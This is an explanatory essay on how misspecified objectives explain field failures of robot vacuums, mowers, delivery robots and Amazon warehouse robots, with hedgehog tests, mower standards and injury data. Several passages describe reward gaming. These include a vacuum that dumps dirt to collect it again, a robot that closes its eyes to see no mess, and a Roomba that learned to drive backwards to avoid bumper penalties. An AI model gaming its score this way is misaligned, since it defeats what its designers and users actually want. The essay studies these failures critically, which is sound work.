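# What field failures of consumer and warehouse robots show about misspecified objectives

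## How a robot's objective is written, and how to sort its failures

Consumer and warehouse robots are machines that move around on their own to do one job. Robot vacuums clean floors, robot mowers cut grass, wheeled robots deliver meals along sidewalks, and fleets of small vehicles move groceries and parcels inside warehouses. Their publicly reported failures include warehouse fires, injured workers, wheelchair users whose way was blocked, and leaked photographs of people's homes.

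The standard explanation for such failures in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm their makers did not intend, is that the machine pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. This explanation fits some of the recorded failures but fits others badly, because a dead sensor, an unfamiliar surface or an alarm that nobody watches can cause the same damage even when the objective is sound. To tell these causes apart, we need some terms and an account of what such a robot's objective is, which is usually more straightforward than the word suggests.

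### Where the objective sits

An objective, in the sense used here, is whatever people build or tell a system to achieve. They may write it as a reward, a cost function, a rule or a target. Some AI systems now learn their objectives from data, but in vacuums, mowers, couriers and warehouse fleets an engineer has mostly typed the thing in. (Manufacturers seldom publish the code in their products, so the research literature is only an approximate guide to it.)

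Robot vacuums and mowers use coverage path planning. In *Coverage Path Planning*, a survey of 125 works, Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as a path that covers the whole workspace while limiting length, overlaps, turns and energy use. A robot in an unknown room builds a map as it goes, recording whether each cell is free, occupied or unknown and whether it has covered that cell. Some planners then follow a fixed rule, such as trying the compass directions in a set order, which produces back-and-forth stripes. Others score the neighbouring cells with a written reward function and send the robot to the best one. One such function, by Hassan and Liu, has three terms, which reward moving away from an imaginary predator on the map, going straight, and covering the edge of the uncleaned area first. None of these terms accounts for what might be lying on a free cell, or for how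 much the object in an occupied cell is worth to its owner.

Researchers have been slow to apply learning to coverage path planning. In *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, Chuchro (2022) compared a learned planner with the Roomba robot vacuum's built-in algorithm and found little earlier work of this kind. Shen and colleagues still describe learning as a recent addition that supports specific parts of a classical planner.

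A delivery robot's planner finds a route to an address by assigning a cost to each step across a map and searching for the route with the lowest total. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) describes a typical version, which uses a search algorithm called A-star. The algorithm adds the cost of reaching each point to a straight-line estimate of the remaining distance. The engineers assign a high cost to the area around obstacles so that the robot does not pass too close. Because the planner combines keeping clear of walls and arriving soon into a single total, somebody has to choose how much weight each gets.

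That choice can matter a lot. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven navigation methods on 100 simulated popcorn deliveries each on a city sidewalk. Two used a standard rule-based navigation package with weights tuned to hold forward speed, because slow robots arrive late. When a pedestrian appeared, the planner followed those weights and favoured paths that kept its speed up, so it swerved where it might have braked. One version spoiled the food on 29% of its runs, and the other, which located itself differently, on 12%. A method that had learned from human drivers instructed to drive smoothly spoiled the food on 10%.

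In warehouses the usual objective is throughput. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) defines it as the number of times robots reach their goals in a given period, provided that their paths never conflict. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey, lists less idle time between tasks as a common alternative. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) describes a family of schedulers that pursue throughput by choosing each robot's next move with a pre-defined rule, giving up guarantees of quality for speed and scale. In *Late Autumn* (2026), agents built on language models adapted a planner of 9,000 lines of C++ to a particular warehouse. Their one-line objective was the number of tasks completed within a period divided by the length of the period, and it did not include the people who pick and pack beside the robots.

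### What the formula leaves out

Let x stand for the things the objective measures, and y for everything else that people care about, including bystanders. What people want depends on both, U(x, y), but the designer writes an objective that depends only on x, R(x). The robot takes the available action a that maximizes R(x(a)). Because R does not depend on y, the robot will accept any loss in y for any gain in R(x), however small.

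R is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as floor area covered is for a clean home. Harm to something in y is a side effect. In the usual example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase because the vase is in the way and going around it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot could damage many other things (the paper mentions electrical sockets and the walls of the room), and nobody can list them all.

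*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how bad the omission can get in an idealised world where people care about L attributes, the proxy includes only J of them (J < L), and limited resources force trade-offs between them all. It proves that if the robot's optimisation settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

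They point out that this need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem covers the cases where it isn't. If there is no feasible way to keep U above a given level while some attribute rises or falls without limit, then a low enough minimum guarantees that optimising the proxy will leave U below that level. They also found that, in theory, people can keep benefiting from the robot if they revise the proxy at intervals as they see the robot's effects on the world.

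A robot vacuum is far from meeting this theorem's assumptions. It runs for about an hour, chooses among a few neighbouring cells, and has few ways to cover more floor by sacrificing other things the household values. The mechanism still applies, as does the expectation that the damage grows with the machine's power to make such trades.

Sometimes a proxy fails to track even the one thing it was chosen to measure. The standard example is also a vacuum, and it predates the Roomba. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) proposed judging a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", since a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up to raise its score. In the version on a set of University of Minnesota lecture slides, the vacuum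 sucks up dirt, dumps it back on the floor and sucks it up again. The slides' remedy is to score the state of the rooms instead of the robot's activity, for instance by taking off 50 points for each dirty room and one point for each move. Russell and Norvig had already noted that measuring how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing dirt, and this kind of difficulty is why designers use proxies.

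Small details in an objective's wording determine which tricks raise the robot's score. The University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, a piece of teaching code, awards 100 points per piece of dirt, and deducts one point per step and 1,000 if the robot fails to return home. It counts the pieces inside the robot, so dumping dirt and collecting it again earns nothing. Bringing in dirt from outside would still raise the score, but the simulation includes no outside area.

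Goodhart's law is the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that is rewarded for how much bleach it uses. Bleach use ordinarily tracks how much the robot cleans, but the robot can earn the same reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers one explanation of why a small error in the reward can matter so much. In its model, a reward function that gives even slight credit to a step on the way to the goal can keep a maximising agent at that step indefinitely, although the goal carries a far larger reward. Reaching the goal is followed by a long period with little reward, so the agent earns more on average by staying at the step and repeatedly collecting the small reward. For a robot vacuum, collecting dirt is such a step towards the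 goal of a clean floor.

Kim and colleagues' delivery results include an unplanned example of a misleading score. They scored each method by its margin per run, meaning revenue less running costs, and all seven lost money. The method with the smallest loss, $15.75 a run, hardly moved. It averaged 0.07 metres per second, ran out of time on 91% of its deliveries and completed none of them on time. The method that delivered 70% of its orders on time and intact lost $28.40 a run. No robot in the study was optimising the margin, and the researchers immediately understood the result, but a company that chose its software by margin alone would have picked the method that hardly moved.

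### Where the sorting comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also shaped much of the present vocabulary. Its running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot, and it sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first kind, the designer writes the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The vase is one example, and another is a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. In the second kind, the designer knows the right objective but can't consult it often. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but asking the staff about every object would be impractical. In the third kind, the objective is right but the robot's beliefs are wrong, as when it behaves on a factory floor in ways that were safe in an office.

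A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made part of this precise. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, built small grid puzzles, each with a visible reward that the agent receives (R) and a hidden performance function that records what the designers want (corresponding to U). A failure is a robustness problem if the two are identical and a specification problem if they differ. In one puzzle, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, with a box in its way. The quick route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and the hidden function deducts ten points for that.

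In 2018 Ortega and Maini, also of DeepMind, published a three-way division that is still used: specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains it with another robot vacuum. If the machine is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt, that is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because its training included no vases and it has not learned that they are fragile, that is a robustness problem. Assurance covers whether people can understand the machine and switch it off. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, starts from similar categories.

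Amodei and colleagues used a broken vase as an example of a bad objective, while Ecoffet and colleagues used one as an example of a gap in training. Both can be right, because either problem can lead a robot to break a vase. The robot has a specification problem if it recognises the vase but its objective has no term for breakage, and a robustness problem if its objective has such a term but it fails to recognise that particular vase. We need to know what the objective contained to tell which problem the robot had.

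A more serious complaint about these schemes is that they look at accidents from the designer's point of view. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared real accidents with the 2016 categories. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman whom its software had failed to identify as a pedestrian, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. This looks like a case of missing supervision, but the crash investigators found that Uber's managers already had the means to review their operators' behavior and "rarely did so". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system at any moment but was not prepared to. Raji and Dobbe also complain that the categories omit ordinary mistakes in building, integrating and maintaining a machine, which are where many failures begin.

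Their criticism seems right for field robots, and it means adding two classes: one for ordinary defects and one for oversight that existed only on paper. Classes help match each failure to a remedy, since rewriting an objective won't fix a broken wire. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, argues for coding each incident by its failure mode so that the remedy is applied at the stage that let the harm through.

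### The test

Put together, this gives four questions to ask of any incident.

1. Who set the objective, and in what form?
2. Would a robot that sensed and acted perfectly, with that same objective, still have caused the harm? If so, the failure is a specification error.
3. If not, did the robot meet conditions unlike those its makers built and tested it for? That is distribution shift. If the conditions were normal, the cause is an ordinary fault, meaning a defect in hardware, software or security.
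4. Whatever the answers so far, who could have stopped it, and why did they not? If nobody was able, informed and authorised to notice the failure and to stop or repair it in time, there was an oversight gap.

The second question adapts the 2016 idea of "perfect learning" to machines that mostly don't learn. It has to use the objective the robot had at the time of the failure, including its safety rules. Otherwise a critic can call any accident a specification error by insisting that the objective should have been "do no harm", and a manufacturer can call any accident a bug by insisting that it always was. Perfect sensing also adds nothing to the objective, so a robot may perceive y in complete detail and still have nothing in its objective that protects y. In practice, the first question is harder to answer reliably because planner code is mostly private and public incident records are incomplete.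 Investigators often have to infer the objective from the robot's behaviour, and the label is then no more reliable than that inference.

One event can have several labels because harm usually has more than one cause. The second and third questions apply to each cause separately, and the fourth applies to all the causes together.

The test also has to be applied twice, once to the robot and once to its operator, because most of these robots work inside a company that has its own objective. The robot's objective is what its software pursues, and the operator's objective is what the company running it measures and rewards. Kim and colleagues' study includes both. Their scorecard assigns costs to injured pedestrians and to contact with bollards, mailboxes, bins and building glass (about $300 a contact for the glass, to judge by the totals), while the rule-based planner under test used weights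 that favoured forward speed. Economists call the general situation a principal-agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the design of reward functions as a closely related problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, argues that safety depends on the organisation and its incentives as much as on the device. A company, unlike a planner, may also know about a side effect and accept it. Raji and Dobbe stress that a system's owner sometimes gains from exactly what harms somebody else. Finding no fault in the robot's objective therefore does not rule out a fault in the operator's, or vice versa.

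An invented case shows how to apply the questions. A supermarket hires a cleaning contractor, whose robot scrubs the aisles at night. The robot scores a route as square metres scrubbed minus minutes taken, and a rule forbids it to touch people or shelves. At five in the morning, a shelf stacker slips on a film of water the robot left.

The shop has 2,000 square metres of floor, and the robot can scrub it fast or slowly. Suppose people would accept 20 more minutes of robot time for each litre of water removed from the floor. Then U is the robot's score minus 20 points for each litre left on the floor.

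| | Minutes | Litres left | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass | 100 | 5 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Slow pass | 160 | 0.5 | 1,840 | 1,830 |

The fast pass scores higher under R, and the slow pass scores higher under U. The manufacturer's engineers wrote R without a term for water, so a robot that detected every drop on the floor would still choose the fast pass. This failure is a specification error, and the wet floor is a side effect.

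In a second version of this case, the engineers did include the penalty of 20 points per litre, and the robot estimates the water with a camera that they tuned on matt tiles. The shop has just laid glossy tiles, on which the camera reads wet as dry. With perfect sensing the robot would have gone slowly, so the objective was fine and the cause is distribution shift. In a third version, the score includes the penalty and the tiles are still matt, but the rubber blade that gathers up the water splits halfway through the night, which is an ordinary fault. The stacker gets the same bruise in all three cases, but the first needs a new term in the score, the second a camera tuned on glossy tiles, and the third a new blade. If the blade splits on a robot whose score also omits water, the event gets two labels and needs two repairs.

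Two people might have prevented the fall. The contractor's remote operator, who watches or steers robots from elsewhere, could have stopped the machine, but her screen shows only the area covered. The shop's night manager saw the water at half past four, but nobody had given him the code for the stop button. Every version of the story therefore includes an oversight gap, because the person who could stop the robot did not know about the water.

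Finally, the contractor pays its site supervisors a bonus for floors finished by opening time. Meeting this target perfectly would still have left the floors wet, so the operator's objective also fails the test. If the engineers add the penalty for water, the robot will take the slow pass and finish an hour later, which gives supervisors a strong reason to switch it back to protect their bonus.

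## Robot vacuums that spread pet waste and robot mowers that cut hedgehogs

The hypothetical floor scrubber left water behind because its score had no term for water. Real home robots have done comparable damage while doing what their makers built them to do, which is to cover an area. Vacuums have spread pet waste through houses, and mowers have cut hedgehogs.

A coverage robot has to detect obstacles, choose where to go next and decide when it has finished. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002 and had sold a million by 2004, according to Fortune's *The history of the Roomba* (2013). Early Roombas had no map, so they drove until the front bumper touched something, then turned and drove on, with some spirals and wall-following mixed in. Given enough time, this covers most of a room. They stopped after a set time or when the battery ran low. Later models map the room and stop when no reachable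 cell is left uncovered. None of these stopping rules measures how clean the floor is. Robot mowers also have to cover an area, inside a boundary that the owner marks with a signal wire or programs in.

### Pet waste

An early Roomba's bumper could detect a table leg but not dog mess, which offered too little resistance, so the robot treated the mess as open floor, rolled through it and carried it to the rest of the house on its wheels and brushes. In 2016 a Facebook post by Jesse Newton, a Roomba owner, about this happening in his home spread widely. Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'* quotes his description of 25-foot trails and mentions other owners with similar stories. KitGuru's *Roomba creators are working on poo detection issues* reports that iRobot had received many complaints over the years.

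An iRobot spokesman told the Guardian that the company saw this problem "a lot," in a statement that Gizmodo reprinted. He said iRobot generally advised people not to schedule the robot if they had dogs that might make such a mess. This advice leaves owners to predict what the dog will do, because the robot's objective doesn't account for pet waste. It also removes much of the benefit of scheduling, which is to have the floor cleaned while people are out or asleep. Scheduled cleaning also lacks oversight, since nobody can stop the robot at those times.

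In 2021 iRobot released the j7+, which uses a front camera and software to recognise and avoid pet waste. Colin Angle, then the chief executive, guaranteed that the feature would work. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports his claim that iRobot was the first company to back such a feature with a free replacement. The guarantee, iRobot's *Pet Owner Official Promise* (P.O.O.P.), covers only solid cat or dog waste and lasts up to a year for a new robot. iRobot now lists ten eligible models.

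The promise also changed iRobot's objective by giving the company a financial reason to keep the detection working, since it must replace the robot after each failure. But iRobot doesn't cover the full cost of a failure. Its *Roomba® j7 Robot Vacuum* page limits the offer to a replacement product, so the owner still pays for the carpet.

For other objects, the j7+ relies partly on its owner. Consumer Reports explains that the robot photographs an obstacle and the owner decides in the app whether to mark a keep-out zone there. Owners can therefore protect things the engineers did not foresee, but cameras in home robots have also led to privacy harms.

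### What a penalty needs in order to work

A small example shows why iRobot needed both a camera and a new rule. Suppose the robot gets one point for each cell it covers in a room of 20 cells. Nineteen cells hold dust that a person could sweep up in a minute each. The eighth cell on the robot's route holds dog waste that would take five minutes to clean up. If the robot drives through the waste, it smears that cell and the twelve after it, and each one takes five minutes to scrub.

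| Plan | Points for coverage | Minutes of cleaning left | Points with a penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Cover all 20 cells | 20 | 65 | −40 |
| Go around the pile | 19 | 5 | 19 |

Full coverage earns the most points, and it leaves the floor in a worse state than if the robot had never left its dock.

Suppose the engineers deduct 60 points for driving through waste, about one for each extra minute of work it causes. The best plan is now to go around the pile, but a robot with only a bumper can't detect the pile in time to avoid it. If there is waste on the floor in one run out of 100, and it is equally likely to be in any of the 20 cells, each cell has a one in 2,000 chance of containing it. Entering a cell earns one point and loses an expected 60/2,000 = 0.03 points, so the robot still covers everything. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the robot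 keeps entering every cell until the penalty exceeds 2,000 points, and then it stays on its dock because entering any cell would lose more points on average than it earns.

If the robot is then given a camera that flags 95% of piles and wrongly flags 1% of clean cells, most flags are false because piles are so rare. A flagged cell has only about a 4.5% chance of holding waste. The expected loss from entering it is 60 × 0.045 = 2.7 points, which is more than the one point for covering it, so the robot goes around. An unflagged cell has about a one in 40,000 chance of holding waste, so the robot cleans it as usual.

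The size of the penalty still matters. With a penalty of 10 points, the expected loss in a flagged cell would be 0.45 points, and the robot would drive through a pile that its camera had flagged. With no penalty, it would drive through the pile even if its camera were perfect. The engineers would also have to change the stopping rule so that a run can end with 19 cells covered.

A penalty can also go wrong if it depends on a sensor that covers only part of the robot. In 2018 a hobbyist posting on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, with a reward for speed and a penalty for pressing the bumper. The network learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumper on its back. The example is now common in AI safety, but it comes from one short post about a home-made system and is not evidence about the software iRobot sells. The mechanism is still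 plausible. The penalty used bumper presses as a proxy for collisions, and a more sensitive front bumper would not have detected collisions at the back.

### Hedgehogs

European hedgehogs are nocturnal, and their numbers are falling in several countries. Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, explains that German noise rules forbid the use of garden machines at night and on Sundays, but robot mowers usually run below the noise limit and are exempt. The rules protect people's sleep, but they allow a mower below the limit to run unattended all night, while hedgehogs are feeding on the lawn.

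The biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen has led most of the research on what happens when robot mowers encounter hedgehogs. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 mower models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They sorted the bodies into four weight classes, from dependent juveniles under 200 grams to large adults of 900 grams or more. In 216 runs, they tested each model on one animal from each class in three positions: lying on its side with its back to the mower, lying on its side with its belly to the mower, and standing up facing it. The mower usually started three metres away so that its blades would be at full speed when it reached the hedgehog.

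No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. In many runs the mower nudged the animal or tipped it over, then turned away without visibly harming it. In others it drove over the hedgehog, and a safety sensor sometimes stopped the blades in time. When it didn't, the injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs and, in one case, a partial decapitation.

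None of the mowers detected juvenile hedgehogs under 200 grams. Judging by the totals, in 36 of the 54 runs with these animals the mower passed over the body, which lay too low for the blades to hit. The researchers left those 36 runs out of their injury rates and warned that the wheels might have hurt a live animal. They also set every mower to its highest cut to spare the grass, so a normal setting might have done more harm to the juveniles.

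The blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of the other 180 runs. The Gardena Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten runs, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused injuries in eight of nine. Mowers with fixed blades caused an injury in 27 of 50 runs, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass.

A second experiment supports the main finding but casts some doubt on the finding about blades. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran 19 models, some of them new, at hedgehog carcasses weighing 250 to 600 grams and placed in six positions. They recorded one detection without contact, but when they repeated that run, the mower drove over the hedgehog. They suspect it had first reacted to something in the background, such as their camera. After allowing for the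 animal's height and differences between models, they found no clear effect of any technical feature, although only two of the 19 models had fixed blades. The animal's height mattered more, and the risk of injury peaked at about seven centimetres. The newer models generally did less harm, which they found encouraging.

The hedgehogs in these tests were dead and couldn't run away, so the figures describe what happens in a collision, not how often collisions occur. *Facing Danger*, a companion study, tested live hedgehogs in front of a disarmed mower. According to Rasmussen and colleagues' summary, the animals tended to run away or to stay on their feet, most often with the snout tucked in. This complicates the usual account that hedgehogs roll up and do not flee, which the city of Freiburg (2026) gives in its order against night mowing.

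Records of injured animals are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Berger collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts from 71 German carers over 16 months. At least 60% had been injured more than 12 hours before anyone found them. At least 175 died or were put down by vets, which is 47% of all the animals and 59% of the 295 whose fate was known. The reports came through a Facebook group, and many large rescue centres were too busy to take part, so the total can't be used to estimate how many hedgehogs are injured in Germany.

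The records also don't show which machine made each cut. Berger compared fresh wounds by day of the week, because only robot mowers may legally run on Sundays. If trimmers and ordinary mowers caused most of the injuries, carers should see fewer fresh wounds that day. She found no such drop, which points towards robot mowers, but she had only 121 fresh wounds across all seven days, and the differences between days were not significant. SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben*, a consumer article, still attributes all 370 cases to robot mowers. The collision tests are much better evidence that some mowers can do this damage, but how often they do it in gardens is unknown.

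### A standard written around feet

Mower makers consider living things in the path of the blades, and a European standard, EN 50636-2-107, specifies which ones. It requires the mower's housing to keep feet away from the blades as far as is reasonably practicable. Testers check this by pushing an artificial foot at the housing from all sides with a force of up to 20 newtons. The original test used an adult foot. In effect, the committee then repaired the specification one omitted case at a time, adding a child's foot in an amendment, *Safety of household and similar appliances* (CENELEC, 2018), and a kneeling child's foot in a further amendment (CENELEC, 2020).

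Other requirements are also based on something the size of a person. The 2021 amendment, published by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2021), limits the force a mower may exert on an obstruction to 260 newtons in the first half second and 130 after that. A 400-gram hedgehog weighs about four newtons and would slide or tip over long before the force reached either limit. If a maker uses a contact-free sensor to slow the mower before impact, the sensor has to respond to a rigid cylinder 40 centimetres tall. A hedgehog stands perhaps seven to ten centimetres tall, so a sensor could pass this test without being able to detect one.

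The standard also requires the blades to stop within two seconds after the mower's lift or tilt sensor reacts. Husqvarna gives speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute for its mowers. A mower that kept rolling at those speeds would travel at least 70 centimetres in two seconds, about three times the length of an adult hedgehog. The standard's protection for people was also criticised. According to BSI (2018), the British committee voted against the standard because it considered the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates excessive.

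The committee excluded environmental hazards other than noise from the 2018 text. It is reasonable for a product-safety standard to concentrate on the people who use the product, but manufacturers design to the standard, and a mower could meet every requirement and still cut hedgehogs. By the test set out earlier, the standard has a specification error.

### Is this a failure of sensing?

An engineer could object that these failures have little to do with objectives and call for better sensors, since the Roomba couldn't detect the waste and the mower couldn't detect the hedgehog.

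The objection is partly right about the vacuum, which did need a better sensor. In the 20-cell room, a penalty for hitting waste is useless if the robot can't detect the waste. But a robot with perfect vision and the old score would still drive through the pile to earn its twentieth point. As far as anyone can tell from outside, early Roombas had no rule about waste at all, so this is still a specification error. The inability to detect waste was a second defect that iRobot had to fix at the same time.

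The objection is stronger for the mowers. Their rule to turn away from obstructions gives hedgehogs some protection, and in many of Rasmussen's runs the mowers did turn away. How to classify the other runs depends on how the maker wrote the rule. If the rule is to turn away from any object, perfect sensing would have saved the hedgehog, and the failure was distribution shift, because the mower met a small, soft body unlike the obstacles its makers had in mind. If the rule is to turn when the force on the bumper or the current in the wheel motor passes a threshold, a light animal may never reach that threshold, however accurately the mower measures it. That would be a specification error like the backwards Roomba's. Without the makers' code, we can't say which it was for most models.

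A robot's sensors depend partly on its objective, because sensors cost money and a company has little reason to pay for one that detects something neither the product's objective nor regulations cover. iRobot added its camera after years of complaints about pet waste. The less harmful mowers appeared after the first hedgehog tests had drawn attention to the problem, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the tests were the reason.

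### A hedgehog test and the night bans

Rasmussen and colleagues propose adding the missing hedgehog test to the standard. Each mower would be run at two dummy hedgehogs, one seven centimetres tall and one at least ten, 60 times each. To be labelled safe for hedgehogs, it would have to do no more than nudge or tip the dummy in all 120 runs. Even this strict rule would not rule out rare injuries. A mower that injured one hedgehog in every 100 encounters would still have about a 30% chance of passing. The test would also not cover the juveniles under 200 grams that no mower detected, because the smaller dummy represents a young hedgehog that has already left its mother.

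*Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a Green party motion in the German parliament, reports that five robot mowers tested in 2025 did not reliably avoid hedgehogs. It also reports that recent models have improved considerably, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. Germany still has no standard test that shows buyers which mowers reliably avoid hedgehogs.

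Many German authorities have restricted when robot mowers may run. Cologne's ban took effect on 1 October 2024. City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026) describes a ban, in place since April 2025, from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise. Erlangen's ban has fixed hours, from 7 pm to 8 am. Freiburg issued its order in July 2026, and the district of Kassel announced a ban the same month, as ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported. By August, ntv was reporting bans by several towns and districts in Hesse. It is less clear whether Munich has a ban. The Green motion lists it among the cities that do, but a paper from the city recommends lobbying for a national rule instead of issuing a ban.

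Attempts at a national rule have stalled so far. The federal government has not pursued an earlier draft, according to the city of Karlsruhe, although the association of German cities backed a ban in January 2026. The Green motion would require manufacturers to program new mowers from 2027 not to run at night, whatever the owner's settings, and would make a hedgehog test a condition of sale by 2030.

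A night ban on robot mowers uses darkness as a proxy for the presence of hedgehogs. The proxy is good, but some hedgehogs are active by day, and the ban also stops mowers that would never hurt a hedgehog. A motion in the Karlsruhe council proposed that the city consider exempting machines that demonstrably cause no harm, although, according to the motion, no standard exists for proving this.

Bans are also hard to enforce, because mowing happens in private gardens at night. Cologne's nature conservation authority told Karlsruhe that it had received no reports of violations, which could mean that owners comply or that nobody is checking. The Greens want the block in software partly for this reason. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the government of the Swiss canton of Bern came out against a night ban in November 2026, because the authorities lack the staff to enforce one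 and existing law already punishes people who injure a hedgehog. The cantonal parliament has yet to vote. Punishing injuries takes no patrols, but somebody must find the hedgehog and trace the wound to a particular mower, and most of the animals in Berger's records had been injured at least half a day before anyone found them.

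## Robots and injury rates in Amazon warehouses

Amazon's warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone, because they change the work people do beside them. The robots bring shelves to workers quickly, as Amazon intended, and Amazon then expects each worker to handle more items an hour.

### How the robots changed the job

In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk the aisles to find the items customers have ordered. Amazon acquired a different method, called goods-to-person picking, when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. A low robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a picker standing at a workstation, who takes out an item and puts it in a bin.

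Amazon automated the carrying without solving the harder problem of grasping, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 explains in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that can grasp goods or parcels. Amazon developed one of these arms, Vulcan, partly so that workers would climb ladders less often. In early 2025 it retrieved the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, and its software passed about a fifth of all requests to people because it could not find a workable plan. People therefore still do much of the picking.

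Pickers who no longer walked between items also lost the breaks that walking gave them. Those who once had to scan about 100 items an hour were expected to scan up to 400 at robotic sites, according to Reveal's *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on internal company records. At the highest rate, a picker has nine seconds per item instead of 36. Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, told Reveal that she at first thought the robots were "so cool" but soon wished she could go back to walking all day. In December 2015 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warned Amazon about repeated bending and long hours of standing at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. It recommended an extra rest break and rotating workers between jobs.

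Introducing robots can appear to make warehouse work safer or more dangerous, depending on whether injuries are counted per item or per picker. If robots halve the chance of injury per item but each picker handles four times as many items, injuries per picker double.

### A comparison of 141 warehouses

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) uses yearly injury records from 2016 to 2020 for 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, some with robots and some without. US employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or leads to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The study classes a recorded injury as severe if the worker missed days of work and non-severe if not. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

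The fall makes sense because the robots do the heavy carrying and save people long walks. The researchers attribute the rise at least partly to the faster pace, and tested this using periods of heavy demand, such as Black Friday and Prime Day. They measured how much more sprains and strains increased at those times than cuts, fractures and bruises, then compared that difference between robotic and traditional sites. Overtime and inexperienced seasonal staff should not distort the result as long as they raise both types of injury equally, and permanent differences between the two groups of warehouses cancel out. The relative increase in sprains and strains was larger at the robotic sites, as expected if the faster pace causes injuries.

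The team also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an article from Greenwood's university, George Mason, workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than working at a traditional site. But they also described pick rates two to three times as high in some cases, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out".

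Amazon decided which warehouses got robots, so warehouses with and without them may differ in other ways that affect injuries. The study's records cover only Amazon and stop in 2020, before the company introduced its newer workstations and robot arms. People who post about their jobs may not be typical workers.

We also can't tell from the two percentages alone whether robots raised the total number of injuries, because that depends on the original mix. The total rises if non-severe injuries made up more than about a third of it. Suppose a traditional warehouse has three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. With robots, it would have about 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe, and the total would rise from 6 to 7.1. If it started with 4.5 severe and 1.5 non-severe, the total would fall to about 5.4.

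### Reveal's figures against Amazon's

Reveal had weekly data on more than 150 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed days off or had to do restricted work. Among the most common type of fulfilment centre, which ships small and medium-sized items, sites with robots had a serious injury rate more than 50% higher than sites without them. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon disputed this use of "serious" and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers.

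In 2023 Amazon reported the opposite result for 2022, with lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries (those that lead to days off) at its robotic sites. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023) puts the gaps at 15% and 18%, respectively.

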